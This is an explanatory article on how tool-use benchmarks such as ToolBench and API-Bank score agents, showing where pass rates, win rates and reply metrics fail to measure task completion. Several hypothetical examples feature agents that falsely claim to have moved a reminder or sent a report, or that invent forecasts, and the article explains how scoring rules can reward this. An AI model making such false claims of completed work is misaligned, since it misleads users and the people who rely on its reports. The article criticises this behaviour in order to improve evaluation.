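# What Pass-Rate and Path-Efficiency Scores on Tool-Use Benchmarks Do and Do Not Measure

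## How tool-using language models are tested

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well a language model can operate other programs, for instance to look up the weather, search for a film or set an alarm. A tool, or API (application programming interface), is an outside program that the model can call by name with named arguments. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program has to detect each tool call in that text, run the tool, and add the result to the model's input. A model that runs in this loop until it gives an answer is called an agent.

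Researchers compare agents by the share of tasks they pass, the number of tool calls they make, and how often their calls or answers are correct. The meaning of these figures depends on where the tasks came from and which part of the agent's work the evaluator (a program, a person or another language model) scored. ToolBench and API-Bank, two benchmarks from 2023, differ in both respects.

### One task from request to answer

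One prompt in *API-Bank* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) contains a small worked example in which a user asks for the value of (5+3)*6. The agent starts with only a tool for finding other tools, so its first call is a search with the keyword "calculator". The search returns the calculator's name, a short description and its one argument, `formula`, which takes integers, brackets and the four basic operators. The agent then calls `Calculator(formula='(5+3)*6')`, gets 48 and gives the user that answer in a sentence.

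Longer tasks repeat the same cycle. If $q$ is the request, $a$ an action by the agent and $r$ the result that comes back, then the model $M$ produces its action at step $t$ from everything so far:

$$a_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid q, a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The sign $\sim$ means the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same task can differ. The trajectory, or path, is the ordered record of calls, results and final answer. Some benchmarks include a reference trajectory, a sequence of calls that their makers recorded as a correct solution.

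An evaluator can score an agent at several points. It can check a single call, such as whether the agent picked the calculator and entered the right formula. It can count the steps in the whole path or compare them with a reference trajectory. It can also read only the final answer. Where a tool changes something, the evaluator can inspect the resulting state. The calculator changes nothing, but API-Bank also has tools that add, modify and delete reminders in a small database. After a request to move a reminder to three o'clock, the evaluator can check whether the database holds a reminder for that time.

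These scores can differ for the same attempt. A model that does the sum without the calculator answers 48 but makes no correct call. An agent that searches three times before it finds the calculator reaches the same answer by a longer path. An agent that tells the user "I've moved your reminder" without making the call would pass an evaluation that checks only the answer, even though the reminder was not moved.

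### How ToolBench was built

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2024) made ToolBench mainly as training data, but included a set of test requests. They took the tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer access to their services. Each tool is a bundle of related APIs. A film tool, for example, may have one API for searching by title and another for listing genres. An initial crawl gave 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs. The team kept 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs after removing those that were broken, slow or returned junk such as error pages.

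Each call goes to a live server, which may be down or may return something different next month. If a result is longer than 1,024 tokens (fragments of words), the benchmark's software shortens it before passing it to the agent. The software first removes fields that ChatGPT marked as unimportant, then cuts off whatever is still over the limit.

ChatGPT wrote the requests. For each batch, the team sampled a few APIs, gave ChatGPT their documentation and three example requests written by human experts, and told it to write ten new requests and list the APIs relevant to each. The team also told it that each request should need two to five APIs, be at least thirty words long, include concrete values for the arguments (such as an actual street or an invented company name), and avoid naming the API to use.

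Tools picked at random from the whole RapidAPI marketplace were often unrelated, so for requests that span several tools, the team sampled within RapidAPI's own groupings. These were 49 broad categories, such as sports or finance, and more than 500 narrower collections. From a single category or collection, the team drew two to five tools and at most three APIs per tool. This gave three groups of requests, whose labels appear in most tables of ToolBench scores.

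| Group | Where the sampled APIs come from | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | One tool | 87,413 |
| I2 | Several tools in the same category | 84,815 |
| I3 | Several tools in the same collection | 25,251 |

Each test request also has a second label that shows how far it departs from the ToolBench training data. "Inst." marks a new request for tools in the training data, "Tool" marks new tools from a category in that data, and "Cat." marks tools from a category absent from it. I1-Cat., for example, contains single-tool requests from new categories. In most of Qin and colleagues' own tests, the agent received the sampled APIs with the request, so it did not have to find them.

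Test requests have no reference trajectory. Qin and colleagues considered it infeasible to provide one, because the services change over time and a request can have any number of valid solutions. Instead, they use ChatGPT to evaluate attempts against a list of rules for what counts as a pass.

An agent can end an attempt with either "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up". In an example from Qin and colleagues, a user wants a birthday surprise for a friend whose favourite actress is Hailee Steinfeld, and the agent looks the actress up. If the API returns her recent films, the agent can finish by suggesting a Spider-Woman mask. If the only reply is that the server is unavailable, the agent can give up, which sometimes counts as a pass under the pass rules.

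### ReAct and DFSDT

ToolBench scores are usually labeled with both a model and a method. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of the same name, in which the model works through a single sequence of written thoughts, actions and observed results until it finishes. DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree), Qin and colleagues' own method, lets the model abandon a step, return to an earlier point and try a different action, until some branch reaches an answer.

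A thought in ReAct adds text that later steps can use but has no effect outside the model. If an early call goes wrong, a ReAct agent has to recover in later steps of the same sequence. Under DFSDT, the agent can call the give-up function partway through. The software then returns it to an earlier point, shows it the actions it has already tried there and prompts it to try a different one. An agent that never backs up under DFSDT is running ReAct. Backing up restores the earlier conversation but can't undo the effects of completed calls, such as a booking or a deleted record.

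Any ToolBench score depends on both the model and the search method, so interpreting it requires knowing which method was used. The team also used DFSDT to make the training data. They had ChatGPT search for a solution to each request and kept the 126,486 requests for which it found one.

### Requests written backwards from the tools

The requests in ToolBench were written to fit tools that had already been chosen, whereas a person ordinarily has a need first and then looks for a tool. The advantage of this method is that every request comes with a list of the APIs that are supposed to serve it, and a team can produce nearly 200,000 requests with little human work.

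The drawback is visible in the requests themselves. The prompt for multi-tool requests gives ChatGPT examples to imitate. One is built on three tools, for basketball news, cat facts and hotels. The user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, needs cat facts and NBA news for inspiration, and is also looking for a hotel in Houston for the party. Another example, for a surprise birthday party, includes a question about local hotels, but none of the APIs listed with it covers hotels, so the tools could not fully meet a request that ChatGPT was meant to imitate.

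In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had five annotators check 674 of the 1,100 test requests by hand. The annotators judged that 27.6% left out details the agent would need, 21.5% were incoherent and 32.7% could not be solved with the APIs provided; a request could fail in more than one way. A typical flawed request starts with a family film night and ends by asking for the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. The team repaired what it could and discarded 37.7% of the requests. The percentages are rough, since the annotators agreed only moderately about coherence and solvability in a trial on 20 training requests.

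The wording of the requests is a separate problem. *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Tool Representations in Vector Space* (2024) reports that ToolBench requests often follow the pattern "Do this, do this, and do this", and that some mention the API they need, directly or indirectly, even though the prompt used to generate them forbids it. Such mentions make the API easier to find.

Real requests differ from ToolBench's tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a large collection of user logs and found that people combine several simple needs in one message, leave part of what they mean in earlier turns, and switch between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions and chatting. By their count, no ToolBench request depends on information from earlier in a conversation, because each task is a single message.

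Later teams know about the problem and have mostly tried to patch it. The prompt in *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) warns the model against an "awkward patchwork of several unrelated tasks". The pipeline in *EnvFactory* (2026) still samples a chain of tools first, then refines the request to read more like one a person would write. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates apps, goes further by starting its data pipeline from combinations of functions that match a user's intent, because sampling single functions gave requests an "obvious stitched form".

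These flaws can raise or lower a ToolBench score. Ready-made argument values and wording close to the documentation make a task easier than its real counterpart, while missing details and unsuitable APIs make it harder or impossible.

### How API-Bank was built

API-Bank is much smaller, and people did more of the work on its test set. The final version of *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has 73 APIs, 314 dialogues and 753 calls. Engineers spent 98 person-days programming the APIs, which cover everyday tasks such as managing a calendar, checking a bank balance or controlling devices at home. All the APIs run, but inside a closed system. The databases start with the same entries in each evaluation, and tools that would normally fetch outside information, such as the search engine, return fixed results that the team recorded at one point in time. The same call should therefore give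 the same result next year, which isn't guaranteed for a service on RapidAPI.

The team interviewed more than 500 users about what they wanted from a model with tools, and sorted the answers along two lines: whether the user has a few APIs or hundreds, and whether a request takes one call or several. That gives four combinations. The team merged the two with few APIs, on the grounds that they were about equally difficult, and ended up with three abilities:

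- **Call** (214 dialogues): the documentation of the relevant APIs is already in the prompt, and the model has to make the right call.
- **Retrieve+Call** (50 dialogues): the model starts with only a tool called API Search, and has to find an API before calling it.
- **Plan+Retrieve+Call** (50 dialogues): one complex request takes a chain of searches and calls, and the model has to work out the chain.

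API Search takes a few keywords and returns the single API whose description scores as closest to them in meaning. In the second and third groups, the agent must use it before each call to another API. More than two thirds of the dialogues belong to the first group, Call, so a total over all three groups mostly reflects how agents perform when they don't have to search for an API.

Computer science students wrote the dialogues, at about $8 per dialogue. Two annotators discussed each one and two more checked it, and the team discarded 21.5% of the 400 dialogues. These requests were also written to fit tools, since the annotators began with a sample of APIs. But for the two groups that involve search, the annotators went ahead only if they decided that the sampled APIs could together serve one complex need. ToolBench's pipeline had no such human check on each request.

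### Versions and names

The name API-Bank can refer to different tests. The first version, by Li, Song and colleagues, had 53 tools, 264 dialogues and 568 calls. ChatGPT drafted the dialogues, and people checked them and dropped roughly half. The third level had eight scenarios in which a human tester played the user, and the score was the number of conversational turns needed to complete all the tasks. The final version replaced these scenarios with the 50 Plan+Retrieve+Call dialogues. The first two groups have 214 and 50 dialogues in both versions, which suggests the team reused them, although the final paper describes annotators writing them and doesn't mention a draft by ChatGPT.

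Other counts for API-Bank have also been published. Qin and colleagues, comparing ToolBench with similar datasets, list API-Bank as having 53 APIs and 274 instances. The comparison in the final API-Bank paper lists 2,138 APIs in 1,000 domains, but those figures describe a separate training set that language models generated. The test set has 73 APIs in eight domains.

Two unrelated benchmarks are also both called ToolBench, one by Qin and colleagues and the other by Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023). The second, introduced in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, is a suite of eight tasks, including editing a Google Sheet, booking trips and shopping in a simulated web store, with 70 to 120 test cases each. For most of these tasks, the evaluator runs the agent's calls, checks the outcome and reports a success rate. Li and colleagues call the benchmarks "ToolBench1"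 (Qin) and "ToolBench2" (Xu), but many readers will see only the name "ToolBench". In that case, a mention of RapidAPI or the groups I1 to I3 indicates Qin and colleagues' benchmark, while Google Sheets, Home Search or VirtualHome indicates Xu and colleagues'.

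## What ToolBench's pass rate counts

ToolBench's pass rate is the share of attempts that a language model (the judge) labels as passed. A refusal, which gives the user nothing, counts as a pass if the request was impossible with the tools provided, and sometimes even if it was possible. Iskander and colleagues' annotators judged about a third of the test requests unsolvable, so the scoring of impossible requests can greatly affect the pass rate.

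### The pass rules

ToolEval, the scoring software from Qin and colleagues, uses ChatGPT as a judge to classify each request as solvable or unsolvable. A request is solvable if, for example, at least one of the tools provided could help with it. It is unsolvable if none of the APIs is relevant, or if the request contains invalid information such as a malformed email address. The label for the attempt then depends on how it ended and what the APIs returned.

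| Request | How the attempt ended | Circumstances | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Gave up | The agent tried all the APIs extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up | The agent called only a few APIs, or got valid information | Fail |
| Solvable | Final answer | The answer completely resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | The agent tried all the APIs and got no valid information; the answer is a refusal or doesn't resolve the request | Pass |
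| Solvable | Final answer | The APIs returned valid information, but the answer is a refusal or incomplete | Fail |
| Solvable | Final answer | The judge can't tell whether the answer resolves the request | Unsure |
| Unsolvable | Gave up | Any | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer is a refusal | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer resolves the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The agent invented an answer and claims success | Fail |

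ChatGPT judges each attempt at least four times, and the majority decides. Six of the ten cases count as passes, but in four of those six the user doesn't get what they asked for.

The rules don't cover a solvable request where the agent calls only one of three APIs, gets an error and apologises in its final answer. The agent has neither tried all three APIs nor received valid information, so no rule applies. The rules also don't forbid inventing an answer to a solvable request. If the agent tries every weather API, finds them all down and makes up a forecast, the judge may believe the forecast and pass the attempt. Even if the judge sees that the forecast is worthless, the attempt passes on a literal reading of the rules, because the agent tried all the APIs and got no valid information.

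### Three invented attempts

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, and the agent has two weather APIs. Both return errors saying the server is unavailable, even when the agent retries with different arguments, so it gives up. ToolBench treats the request as solvable because the APIs are relevant to it, and counts the attempt as a pass because the agent tried them all.

Another user wants the same forecast and a hotel near the station, but the available APIs cover only weather and exchange rates. The agent gives the correct forecast and explains that it cannot look up hotels. One tool was helpful, so the request counts as solvable. The attempt fails because the weather API returned valid information and the answer is incomplete.

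In the last example, a user asks the agent to send a report to "anna.example.com", which is not an email address. The agent makes no calls and replies that it has sent the report. The request is unsolvable and the reply is false, so the attempt fails. It would have passed if the agent had refused.

The Lisbon agent passes without helping its user, while the agent that gave a correct forecast and was honest about the hotel fails. Each result has a reason, since a server failure isn't the agent's fault and half an answer doesn't complete a task. But anyone who reads the pass rate as the share of users who got what they wanted would misjudge both cases.

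### A 99% pass rate with random tools

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, wrote the pass rate as a formula. Let $N$ be the number of requests that the judge considers non-solvable, $S$ the number solved and $U$ the number unsolved. Then

$$R = \frac{N + S}{N + S + U}$$

All the non-solvable requests are in the numerator, so each one counts as a pass.

This is a particular problem in the open-retrieval setting, where the agent or a search component has to find the tools. The judge decides whether a request is solvable based on the APIs that the search found, so if those APIs are irrelevant, it labels the request non-solvable and the attempt passes. Du and colleagues tested this by picking APIs at random for each request. Their judge, GPT-4, labeled almost all the requests non-solvable, and the pass rate was 99.0%.

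Rearranging the formula shows how large the effect can be. If $u$ is the share of requests judged non-solvable and $s$ is the share solved among the rest, then

$$R = u + (1 - u)\,s$$

A hypothetical agent has a good search component. The judge calls 10% of its requests non-solvable and the agent solves 60% of the others, so its pass rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64%. A second agent searches badly, so the judge calls half its requests non-solvable, and the agent solves only 30% of the rest. Its pass rate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 65%, which is higher than the better agent's.

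Du and colleagues replaced the formula with

$$R = \frac{S}{S + U}$$

and dropped the judge's check for solvability. Instead, they reviewed all the ToolBench requests by hand beforehand and kept only those that some APIs in the full collection could resolve. An agent that finds useless APIs now fails. Scores were much lower under this procedure. ToolLLaMA, the model that Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench data, averaged 25.6% with DFSDT and supplied tools, compared with 66.7% in Qin and colleagues' own results. The formula isn't the only reason, since the judge and the set of requests had also changed.

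In the supplied-tools setting, the original formula should distort comparisons between agents less. Every agent gets the same APIs for a given request, so $u$ should be the same for all of them. The formula would then raise every score and narrow the gaps, but keep the ranking. This holds only if the judge gives the same request the same label each time.

### Six runs on the same 200 tasks

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, tested this on the 200 requests in I1-Inst. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo three times with a single sequence of steps and three times with tree search (DFSDT), always with the supplied tools. They call the single-sequence method CoT (chain of thought) but compare its scores with those Qin and colleagues list under ReAct. They used another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge.

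| Run | Requests judged solvable / unsolvable / unsure | Answers judged solved / unsolved / unsure | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sequence, run 1 | 168 / 23 / 9 | 19 / 170 / 11 | 33.0% |
| Single sequence, run 2 | 165 / 29 / 6 | 16 / 174 / 10 | 31.5% |
| Single sequence, run 3 | 151 / 40 / 9 | 20 / 167 / 13 | 37.5% |
| Tree search, run 1 | 116 / 68 / 16 | 17 / 167 / 16 | 50.5% |
| Tree search, run 2 | 122 / 59 / 19 | 20 / 162 / 18 | 46.5% |
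| Tree search, run 3 | 132 / 54 / 14 | 22 / 157 / 21 | 55.0% |

According to Guo and colleagues, an unsolvable request counts as a pass regardless of the agent's answer. For a solvable request, a solved answer passes, an unsolved one fails, and an answer passes or fails at random if the judge can't determine whether it solves the request. If the judge can't determine whether the request is solvable, a solved answer passes and any other answer passes or fails at random.

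In run 1 of tree search, the pass rate of 50.5% corresponds to 101 passes. The 68 unsolvable requests account for 68 of these, or 34 percentage points. The judge considered only 17 answers, about one in twelve, to be solutions, and they account for at most another 8.5 points. The remaining 8 points or more must have come from random results in unsure cases.

The number of requests judged solvable ranged from 116 to 168, although the requests and tools were the same every time. This variation distorts the comparison between the two methods. On average, tree search had a pass rate 16.7 points higher than the single sequence. It produced only 1.3 more solved answers per run, which added 0.7 points, but about 30 more requests judged unsolvable, which added 14.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo isn't good enough to be the judge. Random errors may not fully explain the gap, though,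 because every tree-search run had more requests judged unsolvable than any single-sequence run, so something about the tree-search attempts may have influenced the judge.

The published figures are not fully consistent. Run 1 of the single sequence had 66 passes, but the maximum possible from the counts under the described rules is 62, even if every unsure case passed. Run 2 had 63 passes, but the maximum is 61. Either the description omits something or the counts and the pass rates come from slightly different sets of judgments.

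Guo and colleagues still found that tree search raised the same model's average from 46.6% to 63.0% on tasks selected in advance as solvable, with a stronger judge and partly simulated APIs. But the original pass rate can't show how much of an improvement comes from completing more tasks.

### Whether an invented answer passes

The written rules and the later descriptions of the computation give different results for the agent that falsely claims to have sent a report. It fails under Qin and colleagues' rules but passes under the computation that Guo and colleagues describe, because the request is unsolvable. Du and colleagues' formula gives the same result as Guo and colleagues' computation. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) describes the steps in a different order: the judge first checks whether the attempt succeeded, and only if it didn't, whether the request was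 solvable. The agent still passes, because an unsuccessful attempt at an unsolvable request counts as a pass. The account in *StableToolBench* carries some weight because Qin and Liang, the ToolBench paper's first two authors, also co-wrote that paper.

Yet Qin and colleagues' own results suggest that unsolvable requests didn't all pass automatically. Vicuna and Alpaca, two early open models, scored 0.0% on all six groups, and Claude 2 with ReAct averaged 6.8%. If a large share of requests had passed automatically, no agent could have scored so low. Perhaps the software failed any attempt without a proper ending before checking whether the request was solvable, or perhaps the judge called few requests unsolvable in 2023. How an evaluator treats invented answers depends on the scoring script, so readers can't infer it from the label "ToolBench pass rate" alone.

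### The solvable pass rate

Guo and colleagues solved this by deciding which requests are solvable before testing any agent. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 about each of the 1,100 test requests and kept the 765 that the models judged solvable. The solvable pass rate is an agent's average score on this fixed set. GPT-4 Turbo now judges only the answers, so an agent can no longer gain from a request being labeled unsolvable.

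The paper requires "more than two" of the three models to call a request solvable, which would mean all three. The project's README (THUNLP-MT, *StableToolBench*, 2024) describes a majority vote, which would need only two.

The meaning of "solvable" also changed. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, a request could count as solvable if just one tool was potentially helpful. Guo and colleagues' prompt counts a request as solvable only if the available tools are enough to solve it and the request includes the necessary details. The request for a forecast and a hotel is solvable under the older definition but would be excluded from the new test set.

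The paper almost certainly swaps two weights when it describes how answers are scored. It states that answers judged "Solved, Unsolved, or Unsure" contribute 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, but the intended weights are probably 0.5 for unsure and 0 for unsolved. The README doesn't give the weights, but the published scores can be used to check them. If unsolved answers earned 0.5, an agent with a score of $p$ would need at least $1 - 2p$ of its answers to be unsure. ToolLLaMA scored 25.2% on one group, so the judge would have had to label at least 49.6% of its answers unsure. In the six runs above, which used a different judge, that share was between 5% and 10.5%.

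The same repository later added a score called final-answer correctness, which a specially trained evaluator assigns based only on the request and the final answer. GPT-4o with tree search averages 45.3% on this score and 30.9% on the solvable pass rate. Both scores are shares of tasks counted as successful, so a reader who saw only the numbers could easily mistake the gap for a difference between agents.

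### How the pass rule affects which tasks look hard

ToolBench's pass rate had already changed once. The first version of Qin and colleagues' paper, from July 2023, described it only as the ability to carry out an instruction within a limited budget. In an early *ToolBench* README, the command for computing the pass rate needs only a folder of answers, while computing the win rate also requires an OpenAI key. This suggests that a program computed the early pass rate without a judge model. A copy of a later README on Ecosyste.ms dates the new version of ToolEval to 29 September 2023.

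The table gives the pass rate of ChatGPT with DFSDT under each version.

| Version | I1-Inst. | I1-Tool | I1-Cat. | I2-Inst. | I2-Cat. | I3-Inst. | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass rate | 78 | 84 | 89 | 51 | 58 | 57 | 69.6 |
| Pass rate in the 2024 paper | 54.5 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| Solvable pass rate | 60.3 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 51.3 | 59.1 | 73.8 | 63.0 |

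The averages are close, but the groups' order of difficulty changes. Requests for several tools in one category (I2) are harder than single-tool requests (I1) in the early results, easier in the 2024 paper, and harder again under the solvable pass rate. Qin and colleagues describe I2 and I3 as the harder groups, even though ChatGPT with DFSDT has a higher pass rate on I2 than on I1 in their results.

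Unsolvable requests are a likely reason. Guo and colleagues' filter removed 47% of I2-Inst. and 38% of I2-Cat., but only 19% to 24% of each I1 group, so a rule that passes refusals raises the pass rate most on I2. The 75.0% pass rate on I2-Inst. is 150 of 200 requests, but the filter kept only 106. At least 44 of the passes were therefore on requests that the filter later rejected, either because the agent refused them or because the judge accepted an incomplete answer. The test samples, the judges and the state of the APIs also differed between the versions, so the pass rule may not explain the whole reversal.

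The absolute numbers are unstable for similar reasons. When *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* reran the new pass rate, the results depended heavily on the version of GPT used. The RapidAPI accounts it used also allowed as few as five calls a month to some APIs, which left fewer valid test samples.

Newer papers often omit these details. *ToolGate* (2026) takes its pass rate from ToolEval and defines it only as the proportion of tasks completed successfully. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) uses "pass rate" in an unrelated sense, to mean the share of tool calls that return something other than an error. By that definition, a call that looks up the wrong city would pass if the server replied normally.

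### Win rate

ToolBench also has a win rate, which compares an agent with a reference agent on the same requests. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT with ReAct as the reference. If only one attempt passed, it wins. Otherwise, ChatGPT reads the two trajectories and chooses a winner or declares a tie. It considers how complete and accurate the answers are, how well each agent explains a failure, how many milestones it reached, and which APIs it called and how often. As with the pass rate, the judge votes at least four times.

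In the main results, half of the ties count as wins:

$$W = \text{share of wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{share of ties}$$

ChatGPT with DFSDT won 56.9% of its comparisons and tied 14.7%, which gives a win rate of 64.3%.

Errors in the pass rate carry over into the win rate. ChatGPT passed 64.8% of requests with DFSDT and 40.2% with ReAct, so in at least 24.6% of comparisons DFSDT passed and ReAct failed. DFSDT won these automatically, before the judge compared the quality of the attempts. If the judge labels a request unsolvable when scoring one agent and solvable when scoring the other, that inconsistency alone can decide the comparison.

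An agent can also win a comparison without completing the task. Claude 2 with ReAct passed 6.8% of requests but won 30.7% of its comparisons. A failed attempt can win only if the other attempt also failed, so Claude 2 won at least 23.9% of all comparisons when both agents had failed. Those wins may reflect real differences, such as a more honest explanation of what went wrong. But its win rate of 34.4%, with ties included, doesn't mean that it completed a third of the tasks.

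Guo and colleagues' solvable win rate works in much the same way. A solved answer beats an unsolved one, and GPT-4 Turbo decides the other cases. This win rate can rank agents differently from the solvable pass rate. GPT-4 Turbo with a single sequence had a lower solvable pass rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo with tree search (53.1% versus 63.0%) but a higher win rate (71.3% versus 64.7%).

Win rates are comparable only if they are measured against the same reference agent. The early ToolBench README used ChatGPT with DFSDT, a stronger reference than ChatGPT with ReAct, while *ToolGate* uses Qwen-3 235B with ReAct.

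### Why refusals deserve a separate score

There is a good case for the original rule. Real collections of tools are incomplete, servers fail, and users mistype addresses. An agent that recognises an impossible request and says so is more useful than one that pretends to have succeeded. If refusals always scored zero, an agent would score no worse by making up an answer, and might score higher if the judge accepted it. The rule also avoids penalising an agent for a broken API, which matters on a benchmark that relies on thousands of live services.

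A single pass rate combines the ability to recognize unsolvable requests with the ability to complete solvable ones. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are solvable. Agent A completes 30 of those and refuses all 40 unsolvable requests. Agent B completes 55, refuses 15 of the unsolvable requests and invents answers to the other 25. Both have a pass rate of 70% under Qin and colleagues' written rules.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
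|---|---|---|
| Solvable requests completed | 30 of 60 (50%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Unsolvable requests refused | 40 of 40 (100%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Pass rate, written rules | 70% | 70% |
| Pass rate if every unsolvable request passes | 70% | 95% |

A company that wants an agent for routine look-ups might prefer B, but one that wants an agent to make payments should worry about the 25 false reports. Neither company can get the information it needs from the combined score. Passing impossible requests automatically is worse, because B gets full credit for its false reports. That version doesn't test whether an agent recognises impossible requests, since the agent's response to them doesn't affect the score.

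An agent can also get a fairly good combined score without attempting any of the tasks. Guo and colleagues' filter removed 335 of the 1,100 requests. If the judge considered those same requests unsolvable, an agent that gave up on every task without making a call would score about 30% under the written rules, more than the 22.6% Claude 2 achieved with DFSDT. The score can also improve when the tools get worse. An agent fails if it gives an incomplete answer while an API is working, but passes if the API goes down and it reports that it tried everything.

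Guo and colleagues and Du and colleagues removed the unsolvable requests, which gives a much clearer measure of task completion but no longer tests whether an agent admits that a request is impossible. Agent B would score 92% on such a filtered set, and its 25 invented answers would not appear in its results. Reporting a completion rate for solvable requests and a correct-refusal rate for unsolvable ones would measure both abilities. This would still require reliable labels for which requests are solvable, and an evaluator that can tell an honest refusal from an agent that stopped too early.

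## Scores for correct calls and correct answers

ToolBench has no reference solutions, so its pass rate depends on a judge model's assessment of the whole attempt. Many other benchmarks specify in advance the expected calls, the tools a task requires, the right answer, or the database state the agent should produce. Each gives a different score for the same attempt, and papers sometimes use the same name for different scores.

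### How API-Bank scores a call and a reply

Li and colleagues score calls and replies separately. For calls they report accuracy:

$$\text{call accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct calls}}{\text{all predicted calls}}$$

A call is correct if it performs the same database query or change as the annotated call and returns the same result. The evaluator runs the call, so a call with a differently written argument can still pass if it has the same effect.

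The open-source project CAMEL-AI adapted its evaluator from the original code. Its version, *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibank*, fails any call whose API name differs from the reference and compares results only if the names match. An agent that moves a reminder by deleting it and adding a new one would fail, even though the user gets the right reminder.

For replies, the team uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how far two texts share the same words in the same order. Let $L$ be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in that order, with gaps allowed. If the agent's reply has $n$ words and the annotator's reply has $n^*$, the usual form of the score is

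$$P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n^*}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the annotator wrote "Your reminder is set for 3 pm", the reply "Your reminder is set for 5 pm" shares six of seven words and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.86, although the time is wrong. "Done, I'll remind you at three" is right but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. So ROUGE-L can't be used as a correct-answer rate.

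### API-Bank's results

The table gives call accuracy, then ROUGE-L, for the models in the 2023 paper. Li and colleagues trained Lynx-7B on API-Bank's training data.

| Model | Call | Retrieve+Call | Plan+Retrieve+Call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 24.06% / 0.02 | 5.19% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.09 | 15.19% / 0.03 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 23.62% / 0.25 | 13.33% / 0.22 | 0.00% / 0.15 | 16.42% / 0.22 |
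| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.50% / 0.10 | 1.48% / 0.09 | 0.00% / 0.02 | 0.57% / 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.40% / 0.46 | 38.52% / 0.38 | 22.00% / 0.38 | 47.16% / 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 63.66% / 0.37 | 37.04% / 0.35 | 70.00% / 0.48 | 60.24% / 0.39 |
| Lynx-7B | 49.87% / 0.43 | 30.37% / 0.25 | 20.00% / 0.34 | 39.58% / 0.38 |

GPT-4 made more correct calls than GPT-3.5 Turbo overall, but its replies matched the annotators' wording less closely. ChatGLM-6B scored 0.15 for its replies in the Plan+Retrieve+Call group but made no correct calls there. *GOAT* (2025), a paper on training agents to use tools, explains that a model can write a fluent reply without having called the API correctly.

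GPT-4 scored a surprising 70% on Plan+Retrieve+Call, nearly twice its score on Retrieve+Call. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's strength in reasoning and planning, but the prompts may also have contributed. In the paper's examples, the Plan+Retrieve+Call prompt includes an instruction to search for an API before using it and a complete worked example, while the Retrieve+Call prompt includes only the search tool's description. Failed searches were the most common error in the paper's analysis of GPT-4, at 67.86%, but the analysis may cover only 28 errors, since the published percentages match counts of 19, 5, 2 and 2.

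The groups may also use different units. The scores for Call and Retrieve+Call are consistent with totals of about 399 and 135 calls; GPT-4's 63.66% is 254 of 399. But every score for Plan+Retrieve+Call is a multiple of 2%, which would fit one verdict for each of the 50 dialogues. The published overall scores don't show which unit was used, because neither 50 verdicts nor the remaining 219 calls would reproduce them. *GOAT* lists a Llama-7B model at 42.22% in the same group, next to Li and colleagues' figures. That can't be a share of 50 dialogues, so the two papers appear to count differently.

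Small models have since overtaken these scores. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, report 79.9% for Qwen3-8B using API-Bank's own checks, although their set-up may differ from the original in other ways. Qwen3-8B got 76.6% when they scored the same outputs by exact match, which requires the same API name and identical arguments after light clean-up. So at least 3.3% of its calls had the right effect but didn't match the reference exactly. The choice of check can also change a ranking. Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-4B on API-Bank's checks (79.4% to 78.7%) but lost on exact match (74.0% to 75.3%).

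### Calls scored with the correct history supplied

API-Bank prompts the model for the next call "based on the previous dialogue context". If that context contains the annotators' earlier calls, the model never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

For the Call and Retrieve+Call groups, CAMEL-AI's code cuts each annotated dialogue just before an API call and gives the model everything up to that point, including the correct earlier calls and their results. It scores the model's next call, then moves to the next cut in the same annotated dialogue. To test replies, it cuts just after the call, so the model's input includes the correct call and result even if the model would not have made that call itself.

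The code doesn't cover Plan+Retrieve+Call. Under the published prompt for that group, the model must stop after each call, wait for the result and base its next call on it. This suggests that the agent works from its own history in this group.

One of the paper's Retrieve+Call examples shows how a supplied history hides compounding errors. A user wants a reminder for a sales meeting. The agent must log in with the user's name and password to get a token (a temporary access code), then include that token in the call that adds the reminder. If the agent entered the wrong password in real use, it would get no token and couldn't add the reminder. In the test, the evaluator marks the login as wrong, but the next prompt contains the correct login and its token, so the agent copies the token and gets the second call right. Its call accuracy is then 50%, not counting the searches.

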